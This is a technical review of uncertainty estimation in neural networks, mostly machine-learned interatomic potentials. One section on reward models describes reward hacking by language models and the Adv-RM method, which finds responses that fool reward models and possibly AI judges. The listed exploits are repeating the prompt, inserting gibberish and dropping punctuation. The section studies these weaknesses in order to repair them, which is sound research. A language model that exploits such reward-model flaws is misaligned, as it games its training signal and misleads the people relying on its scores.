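Training on adversarial examples, the standard defence against wrong labels, also limits how far an attack can move the uncertainty. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, explain this with a problem that has two classes. If class A has a true probability z and an attack can shift the network's probability by β, they derive that the best defended network predicts

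α = z − β(2z − 1).

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, α is 0.82 and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. The defended network is therefore less confident than the data justify, and an attack has to lower the network's uncertainty further to make it appear certain.

They measured the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attack could reach for each image, using 23 adversarially trained networks and 8,000 images from each of two data sets. On CIFAR-10, the average difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one network whose result they considered unreliable. The largest possible entropy with ten classes is 2.30, so attacks could still move the uncertainty by roughly 15% to 40% of its full range. For the ImageNet networks, the figure was about 20% to 33%.

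The protection was also uneven. In a test on six of the networks, the probability that an unfamiliar CIFAR-100 image had higher entropy than a familiar image was between 0.82 and 0.84. After an overconfidence attack on the unfamiliar images, this probability fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks and to 0.35 for the sixth, which was usually more certain about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. These experiments used the entropy of single networks, which mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, so they don't show whether adversarial training would protect ensemble disagreement.

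### Searching for a model that disagrees

If an ensemble agrees on a wrong answer, changing the input may not help, because there is no disagreement to climb. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, keep the input fixed and change the model instead. Their method, QUAM, starts from a trained network with weights w and looks for a change δ to the weights that will

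maximise D(p(y | x, w), p(y | x, w + δ)),

where D measures how different the two predictions for x are. The altered network may fit the training data only slightly worse than the original, by no more than a set amount γ. If the search finds a network that fits the data about equally well but gives x a different class, then the data do not settle the answer.

In practice, the search adds a penalty for fitting the training data poorly and increases it over several rounds. Because repeated searches tended to end at similar predictions, Schweighofer and colleagues run one search per class to find a network that assigns x to that class. They combine the predictions of all the networks found during the searches, giving more weight to those that fit the training data better.

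One argument is that members of ordinary ensembles end up alike because gradient descent first picks up the features most strongly correlated with the labels, since these reduce the error fastest. Networks with different starting weights therefore tend to rely on the same features, and training rarely reaches other solutions that fit just as well.

The earlier example, with measurements of y = x² at x = −1 and x = 1, shows what this can repair. Every curve of the form

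y = a + (1 − a)x²

passes through both data points and predicts a at x = 0. If training always ended near a = 1, the whole ensemble would predict about 1 there, although the correct answer is 0. A search over the weights would find curves with a = 0 or a = 5, revealing that the data leave the answer open. If the models can only be straight lines, however, no line that fits the data gives a very different answer at x = 0, and the error stays hidden. QUAM can thus expose errors that models share because they were trained alike, but not errors caused by the limits of the model class.

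Schweighofer and colleagues tested QUAM on ImageNet classifiers, changing only the last layer. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Images to detect | Single network's own uncertainty | Ensemble differing only in the last layer | Ensemble of different-sized networks | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects (ImageNet-O) | 0.626 | 0.562 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
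| Difficult images of known classes (ImageNet-A) | 0.792 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Misclassified ordinary images | 0.867 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

The ensemble with the most similar members had the lowest score on every task. QUAM changed the same layer and did much better, so the choice of models matters as well as the number of weights that can vary. The images in ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A were selected because ordinary classifiers get them wrong with high confidence, so they are a good test for confident errors. Even with QUAM, an unfamiliar object from ImageNet-O had lower uncertainty than a familiar image about a quarter of the time.

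QUAM needs new searches for every input, up to 1,000 per image on ImageNet. Schweighofer and colleagues report that processing both of the difficult image sets this way still took less computation than training one more ensemble member. A developer could combine QUAM with a search over inputs, though Schweighofer and colleagues did not test this. Where the ensemble's agreement looks suspicious, QUAM would search for a model that disagrees, and adding that model to the ensemble would give the input search a gradient to follow. Doing this at every step would take a lot of computation, but a few checks per input search may be practical.

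### Reward models and text

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and predicts a score for how good people would find the response. Developers fit it to pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, then train a language model to write responses with high scores. This training can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model produces poor responses that the reward model overrates, much as a simulation can drift into regions where its potential is wrong.

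Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, the way an atom can be moved by 0.01 ångströms. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. A program can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step along it usually gives a list that matches no token. Rounding to the nearest token may undo the step or make the sentence meaningless. Trying every alternative is impossible, since a response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions.

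Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a language model to write the inputs. Its weights are continuous, so gradient ascent works on them even though the text is discrete. For a language model that writes response y with probability π(y), the gradient of the average score is

∇ E[S(y)] = E[S(y) ∇ log π(y)],

where S(y) is the score to maximise and E is the average over the responses that the model writes. The program samples several responses, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. It needs only the scores from the reward models, not their gradients.

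The method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. If R₁ is the score from the model under test and R₂ the score from the other, the search maximises

R₁ − λR₂, as long as R₁ > T,

where T is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. Responses below the threshold always get a lower search score than those above it. The aim is to find responses that R₁ rates above average and R₂ rates very low.

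Two models can both give a good response high scores and still differ in how high. Adv-RM therefore weights the second model's score by λ, set between 8 and 12, instead of maximising the plain disagreement. With λ = 10, scores of 0.5 and −3 give 30.5, while scores of 3 and −1 give 13, although the models disagree more in the second case. This makes Adv-RM rely heavily on the second model being right when it gives a low score.

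Both parts of the objective mattered in a test that used a larger reward model as the reference. The method succeeded when R₁ rated a response above average and the reference rated it far below average. The full method succeeded in 93% of cases, compared with 16% when R₁ and R₂ had equal weights and zero without the threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models. Each attack produced pairs of responses and succeeded if the reward model and the judge preferred different responses.

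| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Best other attack, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The weaknesses differed between models. Skywork gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. The success rate also depended heavily on the judge. For Llama-Nemotron, it was 83% according to people and 24% according to Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses may also fool language models acting as judges.

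Bukharin and colleagues also checked how uncertainty relates to quality in the test with a larger model as the reference. Among ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so uncertainty was almost useless for telling good responses from bad. Among responses found by the search, it was −0.70. They conclude that uncertainty is informative only when it is high. However, they use the same symbol for the plain disagreement and for R₁ − λR₂, so it is unclear which of the two they correlated with quality.

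To repair the reward models, they added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each labeling an ordinary response as better than an adversarial one. No human checked these labels. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and the language model could train for two to three times as many steps before its responses got worse. Adding many more pairs reduced performance, probably because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary training.

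Adv-RM misses responses that all the reward models overrate. Responses that one Nemotron model overrated were not overrated by the other. This does not show that shared errors are rare, because the search against the 340B model used the 70B model as R₂ and so selected responses that the 70B model scored low.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a search that needs only one reward model. A language model proposes likely next words, and the reward model's scores guide the choice among them. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, the search lowers the score while keeping the text probable. Minimising the score alone can produce incoherent text, so the probability term serves the same purpose as the Boltzmann weight in the atomistic search. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, the search starts from a language model trained to write bad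 responses and raises the score. Because the method doesn't compare reward models, it can in principle find errors that a whole ensemble would share. However, it assumes that the language model still writes good or bad responses as intended while the scores steer it, which only an independent judge can confirm.

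## When high uncertainty and real failure come apart

An uncertainty measure can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a high-uncertainty input that either has a small error or could never occur in use, such as a heap of overlapping atoms. A miss is a low-uncertainty input with a large error. False alarms waste reference calculations, while misses leave failures undetected.

*On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (Kahle and Zipoli, 2022) measures both faults, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that have large errors, and recall is the share of all inputs with large errors that are flagged. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 structures have large errors, and a developer labels the 100 most uncertain and finds large errors in 80. Precision is 80%, but recall is only 8%, because the other 920 failures were not flagged. The developer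 can compute precision from the 100 labels, but computing recall would require the correct answers for the other 9,900 structures.

The same limit applies to uncertainty-seeking search. The search ends at inputs with high uncertainty, so checking them against the reference can reveal false alarms but not misses. To estimate how common misses are, a developer would also have to label some low-uncertainty inputs. If 100 of these, picked at random, contain no large error, the failure rate among low-uncertainty inputs is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence). Research on misses therefore relies on test sets that are already fully labeled.

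### A test on 3.76 million molecules

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained four AIMNet2 networks on about 20 million DFT calculations and compared the networks' disagreement about the energy with the actual error on 3.76 million other molecules. They divided the disagreement by the square root of the number of atoms to reduce the effect of molecule size. The rank correlation between this adjusted disagreement and the error was 0.229.

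They also used the disagreement to sort predictions into reliable and unreliable ones. A prediction counted as reliable if its error was below 1.64 kcal/mol, the median error on the training data, and 60% of the test predictions met this standard. Labeling the more uncertain half unreliable and the rest reliable was correct for 57.6% of the molecules, so labeling every prediction reliable would have been more accurate.

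That comparison is somewhat harsh, because flagging half of the molecules when only 40% have large errors limits even a perfect ranking to 90% accuracy. A random ranking would score 50%, so the disagreement carried some information, though not much. The published percentages imply the following split.

| | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| Low disagreement | 34% | 16% (misses) |
| High disagreement | 26% (false alarms) | 24% |

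Precision was about 48% and recall about 60%. Nearly a third of the molecules with low ensemble disagreement, about 600,000, had large errors that the ensemble missed. "Large" only means above the median training error, so many of these errors may be mild, and the figures do not show how many were severe.

Mehdi and colleagues instead propose PROBE, a classifier that uses the internal features a single trained potential computes for each atom to estimate the probability that the energy error exceeds the boundary. Its accuracy was 71.6% on the same molecules, and 93.2% on the 24% of them for which its confidence was at least 90%. PROBE had an advantage over the ensemble because it was trained on molecules whose errors were already known, while the ensemble's disagreement used no such information.

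Mehdi and colleagues expect PROBE to do worse on chemical environments absent from the training data, and they leave tests on these to future work. A search for high uncertainty tends to move towards such environments. The search could follow PROBE's gradient, but good results on ordinary molecules don't show where that gradient would lead.

### Uncertainty that falls as the error grows

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, examined what happens when a structure leaves the training domain gradually. Their data were 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite, and one or two layers of graphene, the single sheets that make up graphite. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways:

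- training networks on different random resamplings of the data
- switching off random neurons in one network (dropout)
- training networks from different starting weights
- saving one network at many points late in its training.

On test structures similar to the training data, the energy errors were 6 to 9 meV per atom, and the average uncertainty was about as large as the average error. For individual structures, uncertainty and error were only weakly correlated, except in the ensembles trained on resampled data.

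The researchers then stretched and compressed diamond, graphite and single-layer graphene, and compared the predicted energies with DFT. As the crystals left the training domain, the uncertainty rose at first, but more slowly than the error. It then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three materials, although in graphene and graphite it appeared only when the atomic spacing changed by up to 20% instead of 10%. The predictions were worst for diamond. Its energy should rise when the crystal stretches, but the predicted energy flattened out and the uncertainty stayed low. SchNet, a different type of network, was also overconfident, and its uncertainty levelled off in some cases.

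A gradient search moves in the wrong direction where uncertainty falls with distance from the training data. A search that starts near the training data climbs until the uncertainty peaks and then stops, even if the error is much larger beyond the peak. A search that starts beyond the peak moves back towards the training data.

One possible cause is the hyperbolic tangent, which each neuron in these networks applies to its input. Its output levels off at −1 and 1, so a large change in the input may barely change the prediction. Suppose the correct answer is 1.5x, and two models predict tanh(x) and tanh(2x).

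| x | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference between the models | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 3.50 |

For positive x, the difference between the models peaks at x = 0.53, so the search stops there. At x = 3 the error is more than 20 times as large, but the models agree almost exactly.

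Kurniawan and colleagues found partial support for this explanation. In strongly compressed graphene, where the uncertainty had fallen, the last layer's outputs were at their limits. At a milder compression where the uncertainty was high, the outputs were more spread out. But they were also at their limits near the relaxed structure, where the predictions were accurate, so this effect alone cannot explain the fall in uncertainty. Switching off more neurons widened the uncertainty for stretched diamond but made little difference under compression. With 80% of the neurons switched off, the networks could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

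These tests uniformly changed the atomic spacing in a few carbon crystals. A search can move each atom separately, and the uncertainty may keep rising in directions the tests did not cover. Still, the results show that developers cannot assume the uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

### How much of the error an ensemble shares

Disagreement between models cannot reveal an error they all make, so its value depends on how much of their error they share. Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) measured this for liquid silicon in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*. They trained 30 networks of one design, NequIP, on the same data from different starting weights. On 1,000 unseen liquid structures, the correlation between two networks' errors averaged 0.85. Training the networks on different random samples of the liquid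 did not lower the correlation, which was then 0.88.

A simple calculation shows what this means for disagreement. Let the error of network m be c + e_m, where c is the part that all the networks share and e_m is its own part. If each network's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation r, then c has variance rs² and each e_m has variance (1 − r)s². The shared part cancels from the disagreement, which leaves

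variance of the predictions = (1 − r)s².

Averaging M networks reduces only their individual parts, so

variance of the mean's error = rs² + (1 − r)s²/M.

With r = 0.85 and M = 30, the typical error of the mean is 2.4 times the typical disagreement. Adding more networks would hardly reduce this error, because even the mean of infinitely many would have a typical error only 8% below that of a single network.

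A constant ratio of 2.4 would not misdirect a search, because rescaling an uncertainty does not change the direction of its gradient. But the ratio varied widely when Lu and colleagues tested the networks on eight crystal structures, two kinds of defect and a surface of solid silicon. They had expected the training data to cover much of what occurs in solids, because atoms in a liquid pass through many local arrangements.

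In the crystals, the energy error was up to about five times the disagreement. Two crystal structures, face-centred cubic and hexagonal close-packed, had almost the same disagreement, about 2 meV per atom. The networks described the cubic one quite accurately but wrongly predicted that the hexagonal one was less stable. For a crystal with a missing atom, the disagreement changed by more than a factor of two as the surrounding atoms settled, while the error stayed close to 1 electronvolt. Even in the liquid, some structures with a disagreement above 1 meV per atom had practically no error.

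These comparisons used energies, whereas searches usually follow disagreement about forces. Shifting all the predicted curves by 0.115 electronvolts per atom brought them much closer to DFT, so part of the energy error was a constant offset. This offset does not affect the forces, so the results probably overstate the misses that matter in a simulation. But the two crystal structures are still in the wrong order after the shift.

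#### Similar networks extrapolate alike

Tan and colleagues assumed that the networks they compared had the same model bias, because they shared an architecture, input format and training data. Kahle and Zipoli showed how the architecture contributes to such a bias by fitting eight small networks to the energy of two atoms at different distances. They trained all eight on the same ten points, with a simple formula as the reference.

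All the networks were accurate within the range of the data. Outside it, networks with the same activation function erred in the same direction. At long distances, those that used the hyperbolic tangent all predicted energies that were too low, while those that used ReLU, which keeps rising for positive inputs, all predicted energies that were too high.

When the researchers instead gave each neuron a randomly chosen function, the predictions spread out more at long distances, so their disagreement became a better guide to the error. But at short distances, even these mixed networks all made the energy curve too shallow. This shared error is a problem for searches, which often push atoms together. A less approximate method, which draws many sets of weights according to their probability given the data, reduced the bias further. It takes far more computation, and Kahle and Zipoli applied it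 only to this two-atom example.

#### Different architectures with the same data

Even very different architectures can share an error if they learn from the same data. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) compared potentials that cover most of the periodic table with DFT on high-energy states of 1,000 compounds, and found that they systematically predicted energies and forces that were too small. Two potentials that both predict 80% of the true force agree with each other even though each is off by 20%. Energies that are too low also weaken the Boltzmann weighting, so a search can move further from realistic structures than its user intended.

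*Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) reports this softening across several architectures trained on smaller data sets of relaxations. Adding the more varied OMat24 data nearly eliminated the softening of energies and forces for two architectures. For this error, changing the data helped more than changing the architecture.

An ensemble of different architectures might share fewer errors. Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea, using eleven pretrained potentials, and found rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. On the OMat24 test set, structures with low disagreement almost never had large errors. On a data set of carbon structures, however, the error stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the most uncertain structures.

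The correlations are high partly because the errors span such a wide range, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁶ eV/Å in the collection of metals, compounds and other materials. Separating tiny errors from huge ones is easier than ranking errors of similar size. Liu and colleagues also did not compare their ensemble with eleven networks of a single design, so their results do not show how much the variety of architectures contributed.

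### Errors from the form of the model

Models can also share an error because their mathematical form is too simple. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) call a model misspecified if no choice of its parameters can match all the training data exactly. This is common among potentials that give up some accuracy for speed. DFT results contain almost no noise, so with enough data every fit reaches nearly the same best compromise, and the fitted models agree even where they are wrong.

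Suppose the correct relation is y = x² and the data are many measurements at x = −1, 0 and 1. The straight line with the smallest average squared error is y = 2/3. Lines fitted to different random halves of the data all lie close to it, so their predictions barely differ. Yet those predictions are wrong by about 2/3 at x = 0 and by about 1/3 at x = −1 and x = 1.

Perez and colleagues build an ensemble that shows this kind of error. For each training point, they find the parameters that match that point exactly and fit the others as well as possible. In the example, this gives three lines:

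- y = 0, which matches the data at x = 0
- y = 0.8 + 0.2x, which matches the data at x = 1
- y = 0.8 − 0.2x, which matches the data at x = −1.

At x = 0.5, where there are no data, these lines predict 0, 0.9 and 0.7. Their range includes the correct answer, 0.25, while the ordinary ensemble predicts about 0.67 with almost no disagreement.

The researchers tested the method on tungsten, using a fast potential trained on about 130,000 energies and force components. They drew 500 models from the range of parameters that the point-by-point solutions covered. On test structures, the DFT value fell outside the range of the models' predictions for only 2.1% of the energies and 3.3% of the force components. For an extra atom squeezed into the crystal, the potential's energy errors were 0.6 to 1.0 electronvolts, and the ensemble's spread was about the same size on average. For surfaces, the spread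 was about four times the error. An ensemble that covers errors caused by the potential's functional form can therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms.

Perez and colleagues did not test an ordinary ensemble on tungsten, although Mehdi and colleagues cite their work as showing that ensemble disagreement misses such errors in tungsten defects. The evidence for the miss is Perez and colleagues' mathematical argument. Their method assumes far more data than parameters. They applied it to a large neural potential, MACE-MPA-0, but only by adding a linear correction to its output, and they tested only energies. They used the spread to put error bars on given structures and properties, not to search for new structures.

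### Calibration and pretraining

Ensembles often underestimate their errors, so a developer might multiply the disagreement by a correction factor. Kahle and Zipoli measured the factor needed for three systems, using ensembles of eight networks and comparing forces instead of energies. The aluminium test structures came from a higher temperature than the training data, and the water and benzene test structures had higher energies.

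| System | Network | Factor that covers 90% of errors | Factor that covers all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | DeePMD | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | DeePMD | 7.7 | None |
| Benzene | NequIP | 1.4 | 8.2 |

In water, the networks all predicted the same wrong values for some forces, so multiplying the spread of their predictions by a factor cannot cover every error. The factor that covers 90% of the errors differs tenfold between aluminium and benzene, so a value measured on one system may be useless for another.

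Labelled examples from the right system only partly solve the problem. Calibration data usually resemble the training data and contain few large errors, so they cannot show how large the errors become at the inputs where a search ends. Cezar and colleagues encountered this limit in their test on water. A correction factor also leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, so an input ranked too low because of a shared error stays too low.

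In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) tried to make uncertainty estimates more general by training them on far more varied data. They trained three kinds of uncertainty estimator on the internal features of two large MACE potentials, which they kept fixed. The training data were either 1.5 million inorganic crystal structures or those structures plus about 10 million more. One estimator measured the distance to the nearest training structures, another predicted a variance, and the third used the disagreement between many small output layers.

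On ordinary test structures, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was between 0.20 and 0.64. In a harder test, predicting errors in adsorption energies (how strongly a molecule binds to a surface), the correlations ranged from negative values to 0.76 across seven data sets. A negative correlation means that the more uncertain predictions tended to be more accurate, so choosing the most uncertain ones would be a worse way to find errors than choosing at random.

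Better features and broader data helped. The estimators had negative correlations on three or four of the seven data sets with the older potential and the smaller data set, but on only one each with the newer potential and the larger data set. The remaining failures involved medium-sized organic molecules, which are very different from inorganic crystals. The uncertainties were also often far too large or too small, because the researchers had no labelled adsorption energies to calibrate them with. The test is also difficult because an adsorption energy is a difference between three energies, whose errors can partly cancel.

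Schmid and colleagues then trained the estimators further on labelled examples from the two most difficult data sets and tested them on different molecules. All the correlations became positive. Pretraining can therefore be a useful starting point, but the estimators still needed labels from the new domain where they had failed. The researchers pretrained the estimators and not the potentials, so this experiment does not show whether ensembles of pretrained potentials share fewer errors.

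### What changes when a search chooses the input

A correlation between uncertainty and error measured on a test set applies to inputs like those in the test set. But a gradient search can move an input in any direction that raises the uncertainty, including directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, x and y. The error is x plus a constant, and the uncertainty is

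U = x + 10y.

In ordinary inputs, x has a standard deviation of 1, while y varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The term 10y then has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the correlation between uncertainty and error is

1/√(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96.

The uncertainty U looks almost perfect on a test set. But its gradient is (1, 10), so a step of length 1 along the gradient changes x by about 0.1 and y by about 1. This raises U by about 10 and the error by only 0.1, so the new input is a false alarm.

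The search can also miss failures in the same way. If the error is x + 10y plus a constant and the uncertainty is x, the correlation on ordinary inputs is again 0.96. The search then moves only along x and never finds the much larger errors along y.

A molecule has many directions of this kind, because stiff bonds change length very little in an ordinary simulation. A test set from such a simulation contains little information about how uncertainty and error behave when a search stretches those bonds much further.

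### How good the uncertainty needs to be

An uncertainty measure that correlates only weakly with error overall may still be useful for search, as long as the most uncertain inputs have large errors more often than others. As a rough illustration, suppose that uncertainty and error follow a joint normal distribution with the rank correlation of 0.229 that Mehdi and colleagues found. About 65% of the most uncertain 1% of molecules would then have large errors, compared with 40% of all molecules. The same assumption gives about 47% for the more uncertain half, close to the 48% implied by their results. Mehdi and colleagues did not test a stricter threshold, so the 65% figure is only an estimate.

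Kahle and Zipoli examined the most uncertain predictions by raising the uncertainty threshold step by step. On aluminium, the errors of the selected force components were hardly larger than those of randomly chosen ones. On water they were clearly larger, and on benzene somewhat larger, although most of the selected components still had small errors. Some of these small errors are unavoidable, because a single force component can be right by chance even where the typical error is large. Kahle and Zipoli point out that active learning only has to find enough of the large errors, not all of them, but they conclude that selecting by uncertainty is often not much better than selecting at random.

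All of these results concern existing test structures. Cezar and colleagues checked structures constructed by gradient search, but only near well-sampled liquid water. None of the works on misses discussed here made this check further from the training data, where Kurniawan and colleagues found that the uncertainty can fall.

Retraining provides more practical support for these searches. Simulations of ammonia and of molecules in zeolites became more stable after developers added structures found by a search to the training data, so those structures must have contained useful information. The model in the AIMNet2 test also improved, despite the weak ranking. Mehdi and colleagues started with a million molecules and twice added another million, chosen either by ensemble disagreement or by PROBE. The error fell from 3.03 to 2.82 kcal/mol with disagreement, and from 3.23 to 2.71 with PROBE.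 But they ran each method only once and did not add randomly chosen molecules for comparison, so random selection might have done as well as the ensemble.

Better results after retraining also do not show how many failures the search missed. If the predictor is wrong in a region but its uncertainty there is low, the search does not add that region to the new training data. A simulation may stay stable only because it has not yet reached that region.

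## Comparison with other ways of finding failures

An uncertainty gradient can only change an input continuously. It can move the atoms of a seed but cannot turn nickel into cobalt, so the search keeps the elements it started with. The gradient also gives the search no direction where the models agree on a wrong answer. Some methods that search over different variables or follow a different signal find failures that the gradient cannot reach.

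### Searching over chemical composition

*Proof-Carrying Materials* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) looks for chemical compositions on which a potential is unreliable. It describes each material by eight numbers, such as its highest atomic number and the number of atoms in its repeating cell. A search strategy proposes values for these numbers, and the program looks up the most similar material in a database that already holds DFT results and the predictions of CHGNet, a pretrained potential. The failures it finds narrow the range of compositions that the method certifies as reliable. A proof checker confirms that the certificate follows from its assumptions, but does not check whether the assumptions are true.

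The experiments provide little evidence about which strategy is best, because 93.2% of the materials in the benchmark counted as failures. With 200 picks, random sampling found a failure 86% of the time, and language models 86% to 100% of the time. One language model scored 100% but found only five different materials, while random sampling found 123.

Basu and Chakraborty's main claim is that different potentials fail on different materials. They ran CHGNet, TensorNet and MACE on 5,000 compositions and counted a failure whenever the largest predicted force exceeded 50 eV/Å. The correlations between the potentials were 0.13, 0.10 and −0.01. The abstract calls these error correlations, but they compare the predicted forces with one another, not with DFT.

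The models' failures overlap more than the correlations suggest. MACE failed on 1,335 of the 1,553 inputs where CHGNet failed, compared with about 1,137 if the two had failed independently. TensorNet and MACE shared 3,449 failures, or 94% of MACE's total. The correlations may be so low because a few very large forces can dominate a correlation coefficient.

The structures were also artificial and would not occur in an ordinary simulation. The researchers kept each material's composition and cell volume but placed the atoms at positions calculated from the golden ratio. DFT forces on 18 of these structures ranged from 61 to 2,222 eV/Å, so a perfect potential would have been counted as failing on all 18. CHGNet passed on 13 of them because its predicted forces stayed below 50 eV/Å. It underestimated the forces in these structures by a median factor of 11.6. For brass, it predicted 36 eV/Å where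 DFT gave 557.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether uncertainty could have predicted the failures. For each of 200 materials, they made five copies with random displacements of about 0.01 ångströms and measured how much CHGNet's prediction varied. The correlation between this variation and failure was 0.039. If failures were as common in this sample as in the benchmark, CHGNet succeeded on only about 14 of the 200 materials, too few for a reliable comparison.

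The variation is also a different quantity from the disagreement that a gradient search climbs. If the displacements have standard deviation σ, the variance of the predicted energy is approximately

σ² |F|²,

where F is the list of all predicted forces. This measures how steep the predicted energy is, and it would be just as large for a perfect potential with the same forces. The paper attributes the measure to CAGO, but Cezar and colleagues used the disagreement within a committee.

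A classifier trained on the eight numbers predicted failures on unseen materials well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.938. However, it predicts whether CHGNet's force exceeds 50 eV/Å, which a user can find out by running CHGNet. In a simulated search for thermoelectric materials, CHGNet alone identified 244 of 488 stable candidates. Adding MACE and 130 DFT calculations on randomly chosen candidates raised this to 296. Running the 130 calculations on the candidates that the classifier rated riskiest instead raised it to 306. Most of the improvement came from the second potential and the extra calculations.

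Searching over composition makes sense because following a gradient in atomic positions cannot change composition. A convincing test would use realistic structures and count as failures only predictions that differ greatly from DFT.

### Agents that test physical hypotheses

*MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to search for failures. The main agent starts from a potential's benchmark results and proposes physical reasons why it might fail elsewhere. It picks one hypothesis and, before any test begins, records the result it expects. Other agents then run the tests on the potential and on a committee of separately trained potentials.

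The agents look for disagreement between the models and for violations of eight physical rules, such as that atoms repel each other at short range. A model that breaks an exact rule must be wrong, even without a reference calculation to compare it with, but when models disagree, it is only certain that at least one of them is wrong. The agents run no DFT during the search. The main agent can reject a hypothesis or pass it on, but only a human expert can confirm a failure.

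An early prototype inspected MACE-MPA-0, a large pretrained potential, starting from a benchmark of 36 adsorption energies. The potential was most accurate for carbon monoxide on copper, coming within 0.04 electronvolts of experiment. But the benchmark tests only the energy at the molecule's resting position. When an agent moved the molecule away from the surface, the predicted energy rose above that of the fully separated molecule before falling again.

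The researchers then computed the potential's lowest-energy path for desorption, in which the molecule leaves the surface. The potential predicted a barrier of 0.208 electronvolts above the separated state, while DFT on the same 25 geometries gave 0.022. None of the three committee models predicted a comparable barrier. At room temperature, the extra 0.186 electronvolts would make an approaching molecule more than a thousand times less likely to cross the barrier.

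A search for maximum disagreement would probably miss this barrier, because stretching the bond in carbon monoxide can produce much larger differences between models. An uncertainty search also scores one structure at a time, while this failure involves the order of several energies along a path. The prototype needed eight lines of investigation to find this failure and one minor one. Confirming the barrier took 50 DFT calculations on path geometries, half of them on a second potential's path as a control.

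### Inconsistent training labels

In a later run on MACE-MPA-0, the main agent noticed that five of the 36 benchmark systems had large errors, and that all five combined nickel or cobalt with an adsorbate containing oxygen. It suspected an inconsistency in the training data and predicted that the same error would occur with six more metals and with fluorine, but not with sulphur.

The agents tested 14 metals with eight adsorbates and flagged every pair that the model predicted to have higher energy when bound than when separated. They flagged 27 of the 40 pairs that the suspected inconsistency should affect and none of the other 72. The model may also underestimate binding strength in the remaining 13, but not by enough for them to be flagged.

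Warford, Thiemann and Csányi (2026), in *Better without U*, had already traced this fault to a setting in the DFT calculations. Standard DFT describes some metal oxides and fluorides poorly, so researchers often add a Hubbard U correction, an extra energy that is never negative. The Materials Project, a large public database whose settings many training sets follow, applies it to eight metals, but only when the simulation cell also contains oxygen or fluorine. A calculation on a clean nickel surface therefore omits the correction, while one on the same surface with a distant oxygen molecule includes it. The energy jumps even though the molecule and the surface barely interact. A potential trained on both kinds of calculation bridges the jump by predicting binding that is too weak, or even repulsion.

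The fault depends on the training data rather than the type of network. eSEN, which has a different architecture but was trained on similar data, also predicted strong repulsion between fluorine and iron. MACE-OMAT-0, another pretrained potential, did not bind oxygen to any of the eight metals, and fine-tuning it on a data set without the correction largely removed the fault. More data did not help by itself, since models trained on OMat24 did worse than those trained on a data set less than a sixtieth its size. Warford and colleagues link this to the many structures in OMat24 that contain an affected metal and very little oxygen.

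An ensemble trained on such data cannot reveal the fault, because all its members learn the same labels and so share the error. If two models instead learned from different data sets with label errors b_A and b_B, and their individual errors are e₁ and e₂, their predictions differ by

(b_A − b_B) + (e₁ − e₂),

which is large wherever only one data set has the fault. Suppose two members of an ensemble put oxygen on nickel at 3.0 and 3.1 electronvolts above the separated state, while a model trained on consistent labels puts it at −2.0. The ensemble members differ by only 0.1, but the third model differs from them by about 5, so at least one prediction is off by 2.5 or more. The fact that oxygen binds to nickel then shows which one. A committee trained on several data sets with the same inconsistent setting would still miss the fault.

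Okuno and colleagues also report a test within one committee member, SevenNet-Omni, which has separate outputs for different training sets. Switching from an output trained without the correction to one trained with mixed labels raised the average energy by 4.8 electronvolts for the affected pairs and lowered it by only 0.02 electronvolts for the others. Most other explanations would not account for such a selective change.

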